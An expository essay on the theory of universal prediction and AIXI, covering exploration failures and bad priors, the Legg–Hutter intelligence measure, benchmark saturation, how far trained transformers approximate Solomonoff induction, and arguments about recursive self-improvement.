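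Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen. In both, button B gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Button A gives no reward in the shorter program and a reward of 1 every time in the other, which is two bits longer. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives A a 20% chance of being the better button. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so AIXI presses B. With ten cycles left, pressing B every time earns 5. Trying A first earns 10 if A is the better button and 4.5 if it isn't, because AIXI can return to B for the other nine cycles. The expected total is 5.6, so AIXI tries A first.

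In this example, AIXI explores whenever more than four cycles remain. It needs no separate rule for exploring and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, gets no bonus for novelty. It tries something new only if the information is likely to add more reward later than it loses by exploring.

If the weights stay the same but pressing A also breaks B in the shorter program's world, the agent can't go back to B there after trying A. With m cycles left, trying A is worth 0.2 × m and pressing B is worth 0.5 × m, so AIXI never tries A, however large m is. If A is the better button, the agent will earn half what it could have and will never observe anything that reveals it.

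### Two buttons

In that example the agent at least had some evidence. In another possible world, the first button the agent presses determines the reward in every later cycle, which is 1 if it presses the left button and 0 if it presses the right. A mirror world swaps the buttons. Both worlds have short programs of about the same length, and nothing the agent observes before its first press distinguishes them.

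An agent that presses left with probability p earns p per cycle on average in the first world and 1 − p in the mirror world. The two averages add up to 1, so every agent earns one half or less in at least one world. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no data to compute with.

A predictor that guesses the first symbol wrongly loses a few bits and then recovers. An agent that presses the wrong button gets zero reward forever, even though it soon learns to predict the endless row of zeros almost perfectly. The argument for unlimited improvement requires that small prediction errors lead to successful action, and this fails even in a world this simple.

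### How exploration can stop too early

The only possible mistake in the two-button world is permanent, but AIXI can also fail in worlds where it could still change course. Hutter had conjectured that, in every computable world, AIXI would eventually do as well on average as an agent that knew the world in advance. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) disproved this and extended the result to any fixed prior. The proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. After that, its observations would be the same in a different world where the action it no longer tries leads to a large reward.

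In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked what any general agent could achieve in the long run. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every world of a given class, its expected future reward approaches the most any agent could expect from the same position. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent has to achieve this only on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Both definitions discount future rewards, so later rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

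No agent meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable worlds if the discount is computable. The proof uses a world where the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. Suppose each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. At the start of a run of 29 downs, the discounted average of the agent's future rewards is at most 0.37. An agent whose average approaches 0.5 must therefore stop making such runs after some time T. A second world is identical except that after T, a run of 29 downs raises the reward for every further down to 1. The agent never discovers this because it no longer makes such runs, so it averages at most 0.5, while always choosing down would average about 0.75.

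An agent can meet the weak standard when future rewards are discounted by a constant percentage per step. Lattimore and Hutter construct one that resembles AIXI but explores in bursts, which are long enough to find hidden rewards and rare enough to lose little reward on average. However, Putnam's construction, with rewards in place of symbols, shows that no deterministic program can meet this standard, because another program can simulate it and reward every action except the one it takes.

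Under other discounts, even an incomputable agent cannot meet the weak standard. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any step t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t steps. After a million steps, an agent has to look another million steps ahead. Exploring that far would take up a fixed share of its time, which is more than the weak standard allows.

An agent can also meet both standards after a disastrous mistake, such as pressing the wrong button. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no other agent could do better from there. They regard this as an apparently unavoidable problem for learning in worlds that don't allow recovery.

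### Priors that fix an agent's behaviour

In prediction, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Their *dogmatic prior* can make an agent follow any computable policy, as long as the policy brings in some reward.

The construction adds a hypothetical world to the ordinary mixture. While the agent follows the chosen policy, this world behaves as the ordinary mixture predicts. After the first departure from the policy, it gives zero reward forever. Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 1%. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture would give the maximum reward of 1. If the policy yields an average reward of 0.3, AIXI keeps following it. The weights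 never change, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy.

The same prior would do little harm to a predictor. Since the ordinary mixture keeps 1% of the weight, the dominance inequality limits the increase in total log loss to less than 7 bits. An agent, however, can lose most of its possible reward in every cycle. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, and the dogmatic policy gets every third guess right. AIXI will then average one third per guess, which is worse than tossing a coin. It avoids this only if it considers just the next reward, because predicted losses of later reward then don't affect its choices.

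Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Its reference machine requires every program to begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All strings get the same weight, so on average every action leads to the same results and AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

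Nobody would choose these machines deliberately, and Leike and Hutter consider them unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a machine and some standard machine be able to simulate each other with only a few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The dogmatic prior also meets half of this requirement, since it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

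Hutter had earlier defended AIXI as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent could do at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter's results also weaken this defence, because they prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some computable world rewards one choice forever and punishes the other, so neither policy can do at least as well as the other in every world.

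### What added exploration can repair

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be best. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp reasons like AIXI but adds bursts of exploration, and it meets the weak standard with any reference machine. However, as Leike and Hutter point out, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Thompson sampling is less deliberate. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture and can lead the agent to try something else. After 500 picks, the chance that it has never picked from the ordinary mixture is below 1%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in worlds that involve chance,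 meaning that its expected shortfall tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends it as a remedy for bad priors.

But continuing to experiment is dangerous when mistakes can't be undone. If each experiment has an independent 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 experiments is below 1%. An agent that never stops experimenting is almost certain to be destroyed. The dogmatic agent would have survived, and if its prior had happened to be true, it would have been right not to experiment.

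Another approach is to limit which worlds are considered. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves its result for finite and compact classes of worlds. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not ruled out, so it either gets the reward it expected or learns that the hypothesis was wrong. However, the class of all computable worlds is not finite, and an optimistic agent in the two-button world can still press the wrong button.

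The best guarantees apply to worlds where an agent can recover from any mistake. *Ergodic* worlds allow this because an agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's about ergodic worlds with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Under this theorem, an agent meets even the strong standard if its prior covers only such worlds and it looks further and further ahead as it ages. Legg identified several other classes of worlds in which universal agents learn to act optimally.

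Many practical tasks come close to meeting this condition because people set them up that way. A player can restart a computer game, and a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Surgery and the release of a virus can't be restarted, so an agent needs to know something before it acts, and another party can sometimes supply that knowledge. Hutter compares AIXI to a newborn animal with almost no innate skills, and says an AIXI robot would need a teacher at first to keep it from running out of battery. A note beside the two buttons would also solve the agent's problem there, provided the agent had reason to trust it. The agent's success would then depend on the note as well as on its ability to learn.

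### A score with a maximum

AIXI cannot succeed in every world, but it can still have the best average. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed such an average as a definition of machine intelligence. Their informal starting point was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg–Hutter measure* gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable worlds μ, K(μ) is the description length of the world, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

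The weights add up to at most 1 and no reward exceeds 1, so no score can exceed 1. A policy's score equals its expected reward in the universal mixture. AIXI maximises that reward by definition, so it has the highest possible score on this measure of intelligence.

Even AIXI scores less than 1. One computable world gives no reward whatever the agent does, so it adds nothing to any agent's score. Each pair of mirror worlds also lowers the highest possible score. If both two-button worlds have descriptions of 20 bits, their combined weight is 2 × 2^(−20), and no agent can collect more than half of it.

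No program reaches the maximum, because AIXI is not computable. But Leike and Hutter prove that programs can come as close to it as we like. One such program stores AIXI's actions for the early steps in a table and does anything afterwards. With a discount of 1% per step, the rewards after step 1,000 make up only about 0.004% of the total, so a table covering the first 1,000 steps brings the score within 0.00005 of the maximum. The proof shows only that such a table exists. Even if each step had two possible observations, the table would need about 2^1000 entries, and no general method can calculate them all.

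A series of programs could therefore improve forever on this measure, for example if each new version halved the remaining distance to AIXI. But the improvements would add up to less than 1, and the later ones would be tiny. The claim that a universal learner has no highest level is true of these programs only in the sense that the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on has no last term.

Rescaling the scores can remove the upper limit for programs, but it can't produce an agent that ranks above AIXI. For example, we could count how many times an agent has halved its distance to the original maximum. This count has no upper limit for programs, but it keeps the agents in the same order, and AIXI is still at the top with an infinite score.

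A more serious objection is that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter build a machine that gives one two-button world 99.9% of the weight. An agent that presses the correct button first scores above 0.999, and one that presses the wrong button scores below 0.001, even if it is AIXI for another reference machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Every machine gives a measure with a maximum, but which agent reaches it depends on the machine.

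Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks grows. They accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but expect AIXI to overtake it once the tests are broad enough, provided both have the same training data. They also suggest that the measure could give more weight to tasks of interest to people now and in the future. This would make it more relevant, but the score would still have a maximum because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

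We can't tell from the maximum how far below it people are. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine the level it reaches.

### Faster and more intelligent

The Legg–Hutter measure also doesn't account for how long an agent takes to think, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A chess program that chooses the same moves a thousand times faster gets the same score. In practice, speed can matter a great deal.

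Hutter's 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* distinguishes a *speed explosion*, in which the same minds run on ever faster computers, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which the minds themselves become better at achieving goals. Hutter imagined a society of digital minds inside a computer. If the computer speeds up, everything in their world speeds up together. As Genewein and colleagues retell it, the inhabitants might notice only that the physical world outside seems to slow down enormously.

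If the speed-up is a factor of a thousand, the society completes a century of its own history in about five weeks of ours. To an outside observer this would look like an explosion of progress, although no inhabitant has become more intelligent. If the inhabitants need the result of an outside experiment, such as a two-year drug trial, they will have to wait 2,000 years by their own clocks.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. AIXI sets one for a given reference machine and unlimited computing power. Particular tasks can have much lower limits. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake never loses, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't do better than draw. A world needs enough variety for additional intelligence to improve results.

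Genewein and colleagues include both speed and quality in their working definition of superintelligence. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should need less time, perhaps a tenth as much. Faster hardware alone could be enough to meet the speed requirement, but outperforming the experts may require ideas they would not have had.

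### Tests that run out

Practical tests of AI systems have maximum scores for a simpler reason: they contain a fixed number of questions. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is scored by the percentage of problems solved. A system that solves every problem in its top level, Tier 4, scores 100% on that level, and so would a system that could also solve much harder problems. A test is *saturated* when the best systems score close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that many benchmarks have become saturated in recent years.

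Such a test stops distinguishing good systems even before every score reaches 100%. Suppose one system solves 98% of problems of a certain kind and another solves 99.5%, and so fails a quarter as often. On a test with 50 such problems, the weaker system still has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and the stronger one has a 78% chance. If the official answers to two of the problems are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly will score 96%. Scores can therefore level off below 100% even if the systems themselves have no limit.

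Other scales, such as the number of problems solved per day, have no maximum. This number can grow through speed alone. A hundred copies of a program that solves school exercises will solve a hundred times as many exercises, but they may never solve a research problem.

Task length is more informative. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. The scale has no upper end, but METR has to estimate the horizon from a finite suite of tasks. If the longest tasks in a suite take people about ten hours and a system completes nearly all of them, METR can conclude only that the system's horizon is longer than about ten hours. The measured horizon might then stop rising because nobody has yet written and timed longer tasks.

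*Benchmark stitching*, which Genewein and colleagues recommend for extrapolation, combines many tests into one scale. Systems that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two, much as chess ratings use shared opponents to compare players who have never met. This postpones saturation for as long as someone keeps adding harder tests.

The same progress can look small on a capped score and large on a scale with no maximum. Suppose a long task consists of one-hour steps that succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the task. A system that completes 90% of the steps has a time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 7 hours. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on single steps but makes the horizon ten times as long.

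But a scale with no upper end can still have a highest achievable score. Suppose the task is to predict a series of tosses of the bent coin, and a system's score is the length of the longest series it gets entirely right at least half the time. The best strategy is always to say heads, which gets one toss right 70% of the time but two in a row only 49% of the time, so no learner can score more than one.

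## How far trained neural networks share the guarantee

Solomonoff's theorem is about a predictor that weighs every program. A neural network instead calculates its forecasts from many numerical parameters, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the log loss on examples. The theorem applies to a network only if some setting of the parameters produces the universal predictor's forecasts, training finds that setting, and there is enough data and computing power.

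The link between the two is *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that a system gets better at learning new ones. Suppose a network trains on millions of series of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with all biases equally likely. The network isn't given the bias, so it does best by estimating it from the tosses so far. Laplace's rule gives the best possible forecasts in this case. A perfectly trained network would therefore apply Laplace's rule to any new coin, although nobody programmed the rule and the network's parameters no longer change.

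The same reasoning applies to sources other than coins. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random with certain probabilities, a mixture that weights the sources by those probabilities gives forecasts with the lowest expected log loss. When the sources are random programs, that mixture is the universal predictor.

### What a transformer can represent

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can collect information from earlier positions. The layer handles all positions at once, so the number of consecutive steps needed for a single forecast doesn't grow with the length of the input.

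*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves a limit on what a transformer can compute. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks where each cup ends up. A short program can follow any number of shuffles, because it only has to remember the current order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no single transformer can do this for every number of shuffles when it has to answer without first writing out intermediate steps. The result holds even if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows slowly with the length of the input.

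A transformer with fixed precision can do even less. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can't compute *parity* (whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s) for strings of every length. This result doesn't depend on a conjecture.

A language model can overcome much of this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. It can write down the new order of the cups after each shuffle, or "odd" or "even" after each symbol in the parity problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a 2024 paper that transformers can solve exactly the problems that programs can solve in polynomial time if the number of intermediate steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic had already shown that a transformer with unlimited steps and precision can simulate any program.

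In practice, a network has fixed precision and a limited context window, the stretch of text it can take into account. Suppose the window holds 1,000 symbols and the source repeats a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Once the window contains only zeros, the network must make the same forecast for the next 1,001 symbols, although one of them is a 1. It therefore loses at least 11.4 bits in every cycle, even though the noise floor is zero. A program that counts to 2,000 would predict every symbol. The network could avoid the loss by keeping a written count in its window or in an external file, but no finite memory is enough for every computable pattern.

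### Networks trained on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the meta-learning idea in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a small universal language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They used the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long, as training data. They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One of these was the LSTM, a widely used design, and two others added a stack or tape for storing symbols. Each network came in three sizes and was trained on 64 million sequences.

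Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data where forecasts are easier to check. In one set, the probability of the next symbol depended on a varying number of earlier symbols. A known algorithm makes the best possible forecasts for such sources. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. On another set, which combined 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

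On data generated by the random programs, larger networks had lower loss, and every network had higher loss when the program was longer. All the networks beat a baseline calculated from the length of each program after its redundant instructions were removed, even though they never saw the programs. However, the baseline is only a loose upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, and the gap between the networks and the ideal is unknown.

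The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they were trained on. A learner that had found the program behind a sequence could have kept running it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent the ideal forecasts and that training will find them, and they don't claim their networks are universal.

The straightforward way for a network to imitate a program uses one layer for each step the program takes. But some transformers can reproduce T steps of a finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T.

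### When a small average error hides a large one

Training reduces the average loss, so a network can come very close to the ideal on average and still fail badly on particular sources. Li and Teng (2026) illustrate this with a calculation in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose one opening of a sequence has probability 2^(−30), about one in a billion, under the mixture the network should imitate. Suppose also that the network gives a 50% forecast for each of the next million symbols after this opening and copies the mixture everywhere else. Each altered forecast adds at most 1 bit to the loss, but the opening is so rare that the network's expected total loss rises by less than 0.001 bits.

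If a source with a description of about 30 bits always begins this way and prints a fixed sequence, the ideal predictor loses about 30 bits on it in total, while the network loses a million bits. Training is unlikely to correct the fault, because the opening has only about a 6% chance of appearing even once in 64 million training sequences.

Let η be the network's expected total excess loss compared with the mixture. Li and Teng prove that the network's total squared error on a source with description length K is at most proportional to K + η × 2^K, and that for infinitely many sources, some network with this η has an error about that large. The ideal predictor's bound is proportional to K alone. But if sources are drawn with the same weights as in training, the average excess error is at most proportional to η. This helps explain how a model can have excellent average test scores and still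 fail on rare tasks.

If the tasks that matter are at most C times as likely in use as in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. Developers can therefore limit the error by adding examples of important but rare tasks to the training data, which keeps C small.

The bound assumes that η is finite. If η were finite for the full universal predictor and an endless sequence, the network would eventually learn every computable source, which Putnam's argument shows no computer program can do. For real networks, the result therefore applies only to sequences of limited length or to mixtures of fewer sources.

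### A short rule that training misses

A network may be able to represent a rule, have enough data to determine it, and still not learn it. For example, suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of the relevant switches among 50 are up, and the learner has to find out which switches are relevant. The rule takes 50 bits to state, plus a short program for parity. Each example shows a random setting of the switches and the state of the lamp, which gives one linear equation about which switches are relevant. About 52 examples are enough on average, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

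At each step, gradient training estimates how a small change to each parameter would affect the average loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This requires partly correct rules to do better than entirely wrong ones, and with parity they don't. A guess that includes 24 of the 25 relevant switches predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of them.

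Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is relevant. With 50 switches, the typical difference is on the order of 2^(−25), or 3 × 10^(−8). Detecting that difference amid the random variation between examples takes around 2^50 examples, about as many as there are subsets to try. The loss therefore stays near 1 bit per example. Elementary algebra can achieve a lower loss here, whereas no feasible learner could do so with a secure pseudorandom generator.

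Training can succeed when the rule depends on only a few switches. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that the loss barely changed for a long time, then dropped suddenly as the networks learned such rules. Before the drop, the parameters were already moving towards the relevant switches. The wait grows quickly with the number of relevant switches, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three switches from 50 but nearly 16 million ways to choose six.

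Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that a transformer can learn this kind of parity efficiently if training also scores it on partial parities, such as those of two switches at a time. This resembles Solomonoff's advice to arrange problems so that each step is small, and it likewise requires someone to know which intermediate steps to teach.

### Learning curves and the fitted floor

Developers rarely have a theorem about what their networks will learn, so they extrapolate from smaller training runs. A common formula for the loss is

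loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from fitting the formula to measured losses. The second term shrinks as the network grows, the third shrinks as the data increase, and E is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a fit in 2022 with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values give the loss in natural-logarithm units, each worth 1.44 bits. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.79 bits per token: 2.44 from E, about 0.12 from the limited number of parameters and about 0.235 from the limited data. Training with ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about 100 times the computation and reduce the total to 2.62 bits.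 Under this formula, adding parameters and tokens can never bring the loss below 2.44 bits.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, which would make it the noise floor. But its value is extrapolated and depends on the fit. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered many of the original data points from a chart in the paper, fitted the same formula, and got E = 1.82, or 2.622 bits. For the model ten times the size of Chinchilla, the original fit predicts 2.617 bits, which is below the new fit's supposed floor.

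A better fit wouldn't prove that E is the noise floor. Suppose some of the training text recorded the 50 switches and the lamp. Networks of every tested size would have a loss of about 1 bit each time they predicted the lamp, and the fit would include that loss in E, even though a short program can predict the lamp perfectly. E therefore includes whatever this kind of network, trained in this way, fails to learn over the tested range. A measured loss puts an upper limit on the noise floor, but it doesn't rule out a better predictor.

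Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) explains how smooth curves of this form can arise. His simplest learner memorises the correct answer to each question it has seen and gets every new one wrong. With a finite number of equally common questions, its error falls exponentially. If there are infinitely many questions and the i-th has probability proportional to 1/i^(1+c), the error after n examples falls roughly as 1/n^(c/(1+c)). When c is 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the error to a tenth.

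This learner never discovers a rule, but its error keeps falling forever because there are always rarer questions to memorise. So improvement without a plateau is not evidence that a learner is universal.

Smooth averages can also hide sudden changes. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) that a small transformer learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. It answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On questions it hadn't seen, it barely improved for about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Someone who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

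Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model's skills may each appear abruptly, common ones before rare ones. The loss averaged over many skills would still follow a smooth curve. That curve could predict a future model's total loss well without showing which skills the model would gain or when.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's method?

Some researchers see today's language models as approximations of the universal predictor. They point to compression, because a predictor with low log loss can also encode data in few bits. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. By contrast, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025) that small transformers could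 learn to compress several kinds of data but generally did poorly on kinds they hadn't trained on.

Wan and Mei make a more formal case in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They combine a language model with a code that reproduces any given text. The model and the code together form a program that prints the text, so they contribute to the text's universal prior probability. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code and the larger the contribution.

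Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reply in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a contribution to the prior can grow without approaching the total, since other programs may supply most of the prior. Wan and Mei assume in their later version that the contribution is close to the total. The same construction also works with Laplace's rule in place of the language model, so it can't by itself show that language models are special.

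Zenil and colleagues also object that minimising log loss only makes a model match the distribution its training data came from. It adds no bias toward short programs beyond any already in the data. This is consistent with the meta-learning result, where the mixture's weights come from how the training sequences were drawn. Human text is not the output of randomly chosen programs, so even perfect training on it would produce a different mixture from Solomonoff's.

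One study tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a rule like Laplace's that adds a half to each count instead of one. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it in total. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

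Solomonoff's theorem does not set the limit at 3.32 bits. A universal predictor could give the rule a much smaller weight and fall further behind before the gap stopped growing. On sequences of 256 symbols, the gap settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit, which is consistent with such a predictor. For others it kept growing, which is stronger evidence that they are not universal predictors, though the gap might still level off at a very large constant after more than 256 symbols. The test also left out any probability the models gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model. Some other measurements changed when the digits had spaces between them.

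In 2025, Hector Zenil's group proposed SuperARC, a test in which a system must find short programs for data and use them to predict. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), leading models mostly gave trivial programs that just printed the original data, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The April 2025 results don't cover current models. SuperARC also grades answers against estimates of complexity, because nobody can calculate the exact values.

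In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) avoided that difficulty by using a very small programming language. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and calculated the exact forecasts of a mixture of them that favours short programs. Language models then had to predict a hidden program's output for a new input from examples of its inputs and outputs. The reference mixture was right 98% of the time after four examples, while the language models averaged 62% after eight, with the best reaching 92%.

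High accuracy didn't bring a model's probabilities closer to the reference. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from it than a predictor that always gave equal chances to a 0, a 1 and the end of the output, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 86% of the questions correctly. Extra examples turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times, but they also turned a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times.

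These distances depend heavily on the reference machine. The prompt described the examples as the output of a fixed program, but it didn't describe the programming language. A model might assign higher probability to programs like those in Python, and 13 tiny instructions are too few to outweigh that difference. Most of the disagreement was about when the output would end. But when Ozelim and Zenil compared only the 0s and 1s, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the reference than the simple predictor was.

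One of their measurements doesn't depend on the machine. In 86.7% of nearly 24,000 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits. By the dominance inequality, a mixture that behaved like them would have to give the truth a weight below about one in a thousand. This shows that the models learn these simple programs slowly, but the sequences, which ended after at most nine symbols, were too short to rule out that they would eventually learn them.

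### The incomputable ideal as a target

In 1997, Solomonoff suggested that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that predicting the next token across many tasks implicitly trains a network to find compact descriptions of new data. On this view, the way to move toward the ideal is to train larger networks on the outputs of longer-running and more varied programs.

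Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal applies here too, because every stage of machine learning research would then count as approximating it, whatever researchers do. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather researchers ask which assumptions a learning method makes and which data fit those assumptions.

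One of Sterkenburg's examples is a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues of networks with random parameters. These networks produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, as measured by Lempel–Ziv compression. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doesn't accept the compressor as a substitute for a universal measure of simplicity. The lamp example supports his caution, because a very short program can express the lamp's rule, yet gradient training still fails to learn it.

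Both sides can appeal to the same theorem. Sterkenburg proved in 2017 that feeding a universal machine random bits from almost any computable distribution, not just fair coin tosses, gives a universal predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues independently found a similar proof and used it to choose instructions unevenly, which gave them 137 times as many interesting programs without losing universality in the limit. Sterkenburg thinks this freedom shows how little the theory settles, because it permits so many starting distributions and doesn't favour any of them.

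Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and tested them on the next 64. A mixture that weighted programs by length got 65% of the bits right, while one that gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the 16 bits got 75%. Both mixtures searched the same rules, but the preference for short programs made the forecasts worse on these sequences.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes to learn the starting distribution too, by weighing many universal priors against one another. According to the paper, however, this is as incomputable as the original method, and the paper's practical suggestions may be no easier to follow.

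The ideal has at least given researchers new training data and exact standards for small problems. Its value as a target depends on whether networks trained on this data do better at tasks people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that training transformers on random programs slightly increased their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks. A larger gain would be a good reason to use such data, but it would have to come from the chosen programs resembling the tasks, not from universality.

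## Whether a system can pass its limits by improving itself

The limits described so far apply to a learner with a given program, computer or training method. A system that could rewrite its own learning method might escape the limit it began with, and then the next one it reached. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system improves itself or the research that produces its successor.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) adds that the system must also get better at making improvements. Yampolskiy contrasts this with taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own code. In his illustration, the first pass makes the program 20% faster, the second makes it 3% faster, and after a few more passes it stops improving. The philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if each system can build a slightly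 more capable one, some later generation will be superintelligent. Yampolskiy notes that this proof assumes more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design successors. The program that speeds itself up doesn't meet this condition, because its gains shrink with every pass.

### A threshold for unlimited improvement

For half a century, learning programs improved for a while and then stopped at a disappointingly low level. Critics came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement by machines the "bootstrap fallacy". J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-improving AI* (2007), asked whether those programs had been too weak. There might be a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit, much as a computer with a few basic instructions can run any program. Hall called this hypothetical ability "universality". It requires more than building an equal, since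 a system could start an endless line of copies without any of them being better than the first.

Hall first set out the case against universality. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and no known animal or program has improved itself without limit. To learn quickly, a learner must also favor some hypotheses over others, and a strong preference restricts what it can find.

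One of Hall's arguments on the other side starts from Solomonoff's theorem. Nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations to the ideal it describes, so he concluded that no impossibility theorem can fix a level at which improvement must end. He called this result only suggestive, because the ideal is incomputable. His conclusion agrees with the earlier finding that every program has a ceiling but there is no highest ceiling, though it doesn't show that a single program could pass all the ceilings by itself.

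Hall concluded that universal learners are possible, and he found the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories, become set in their ways and die, but science as a whole keeps learning and replaces its own basic ideas. He suspected that the average person falls just short of universality. If so, AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and work as a community before they could improve without limit, and Hall expected this to slow any takeoff.

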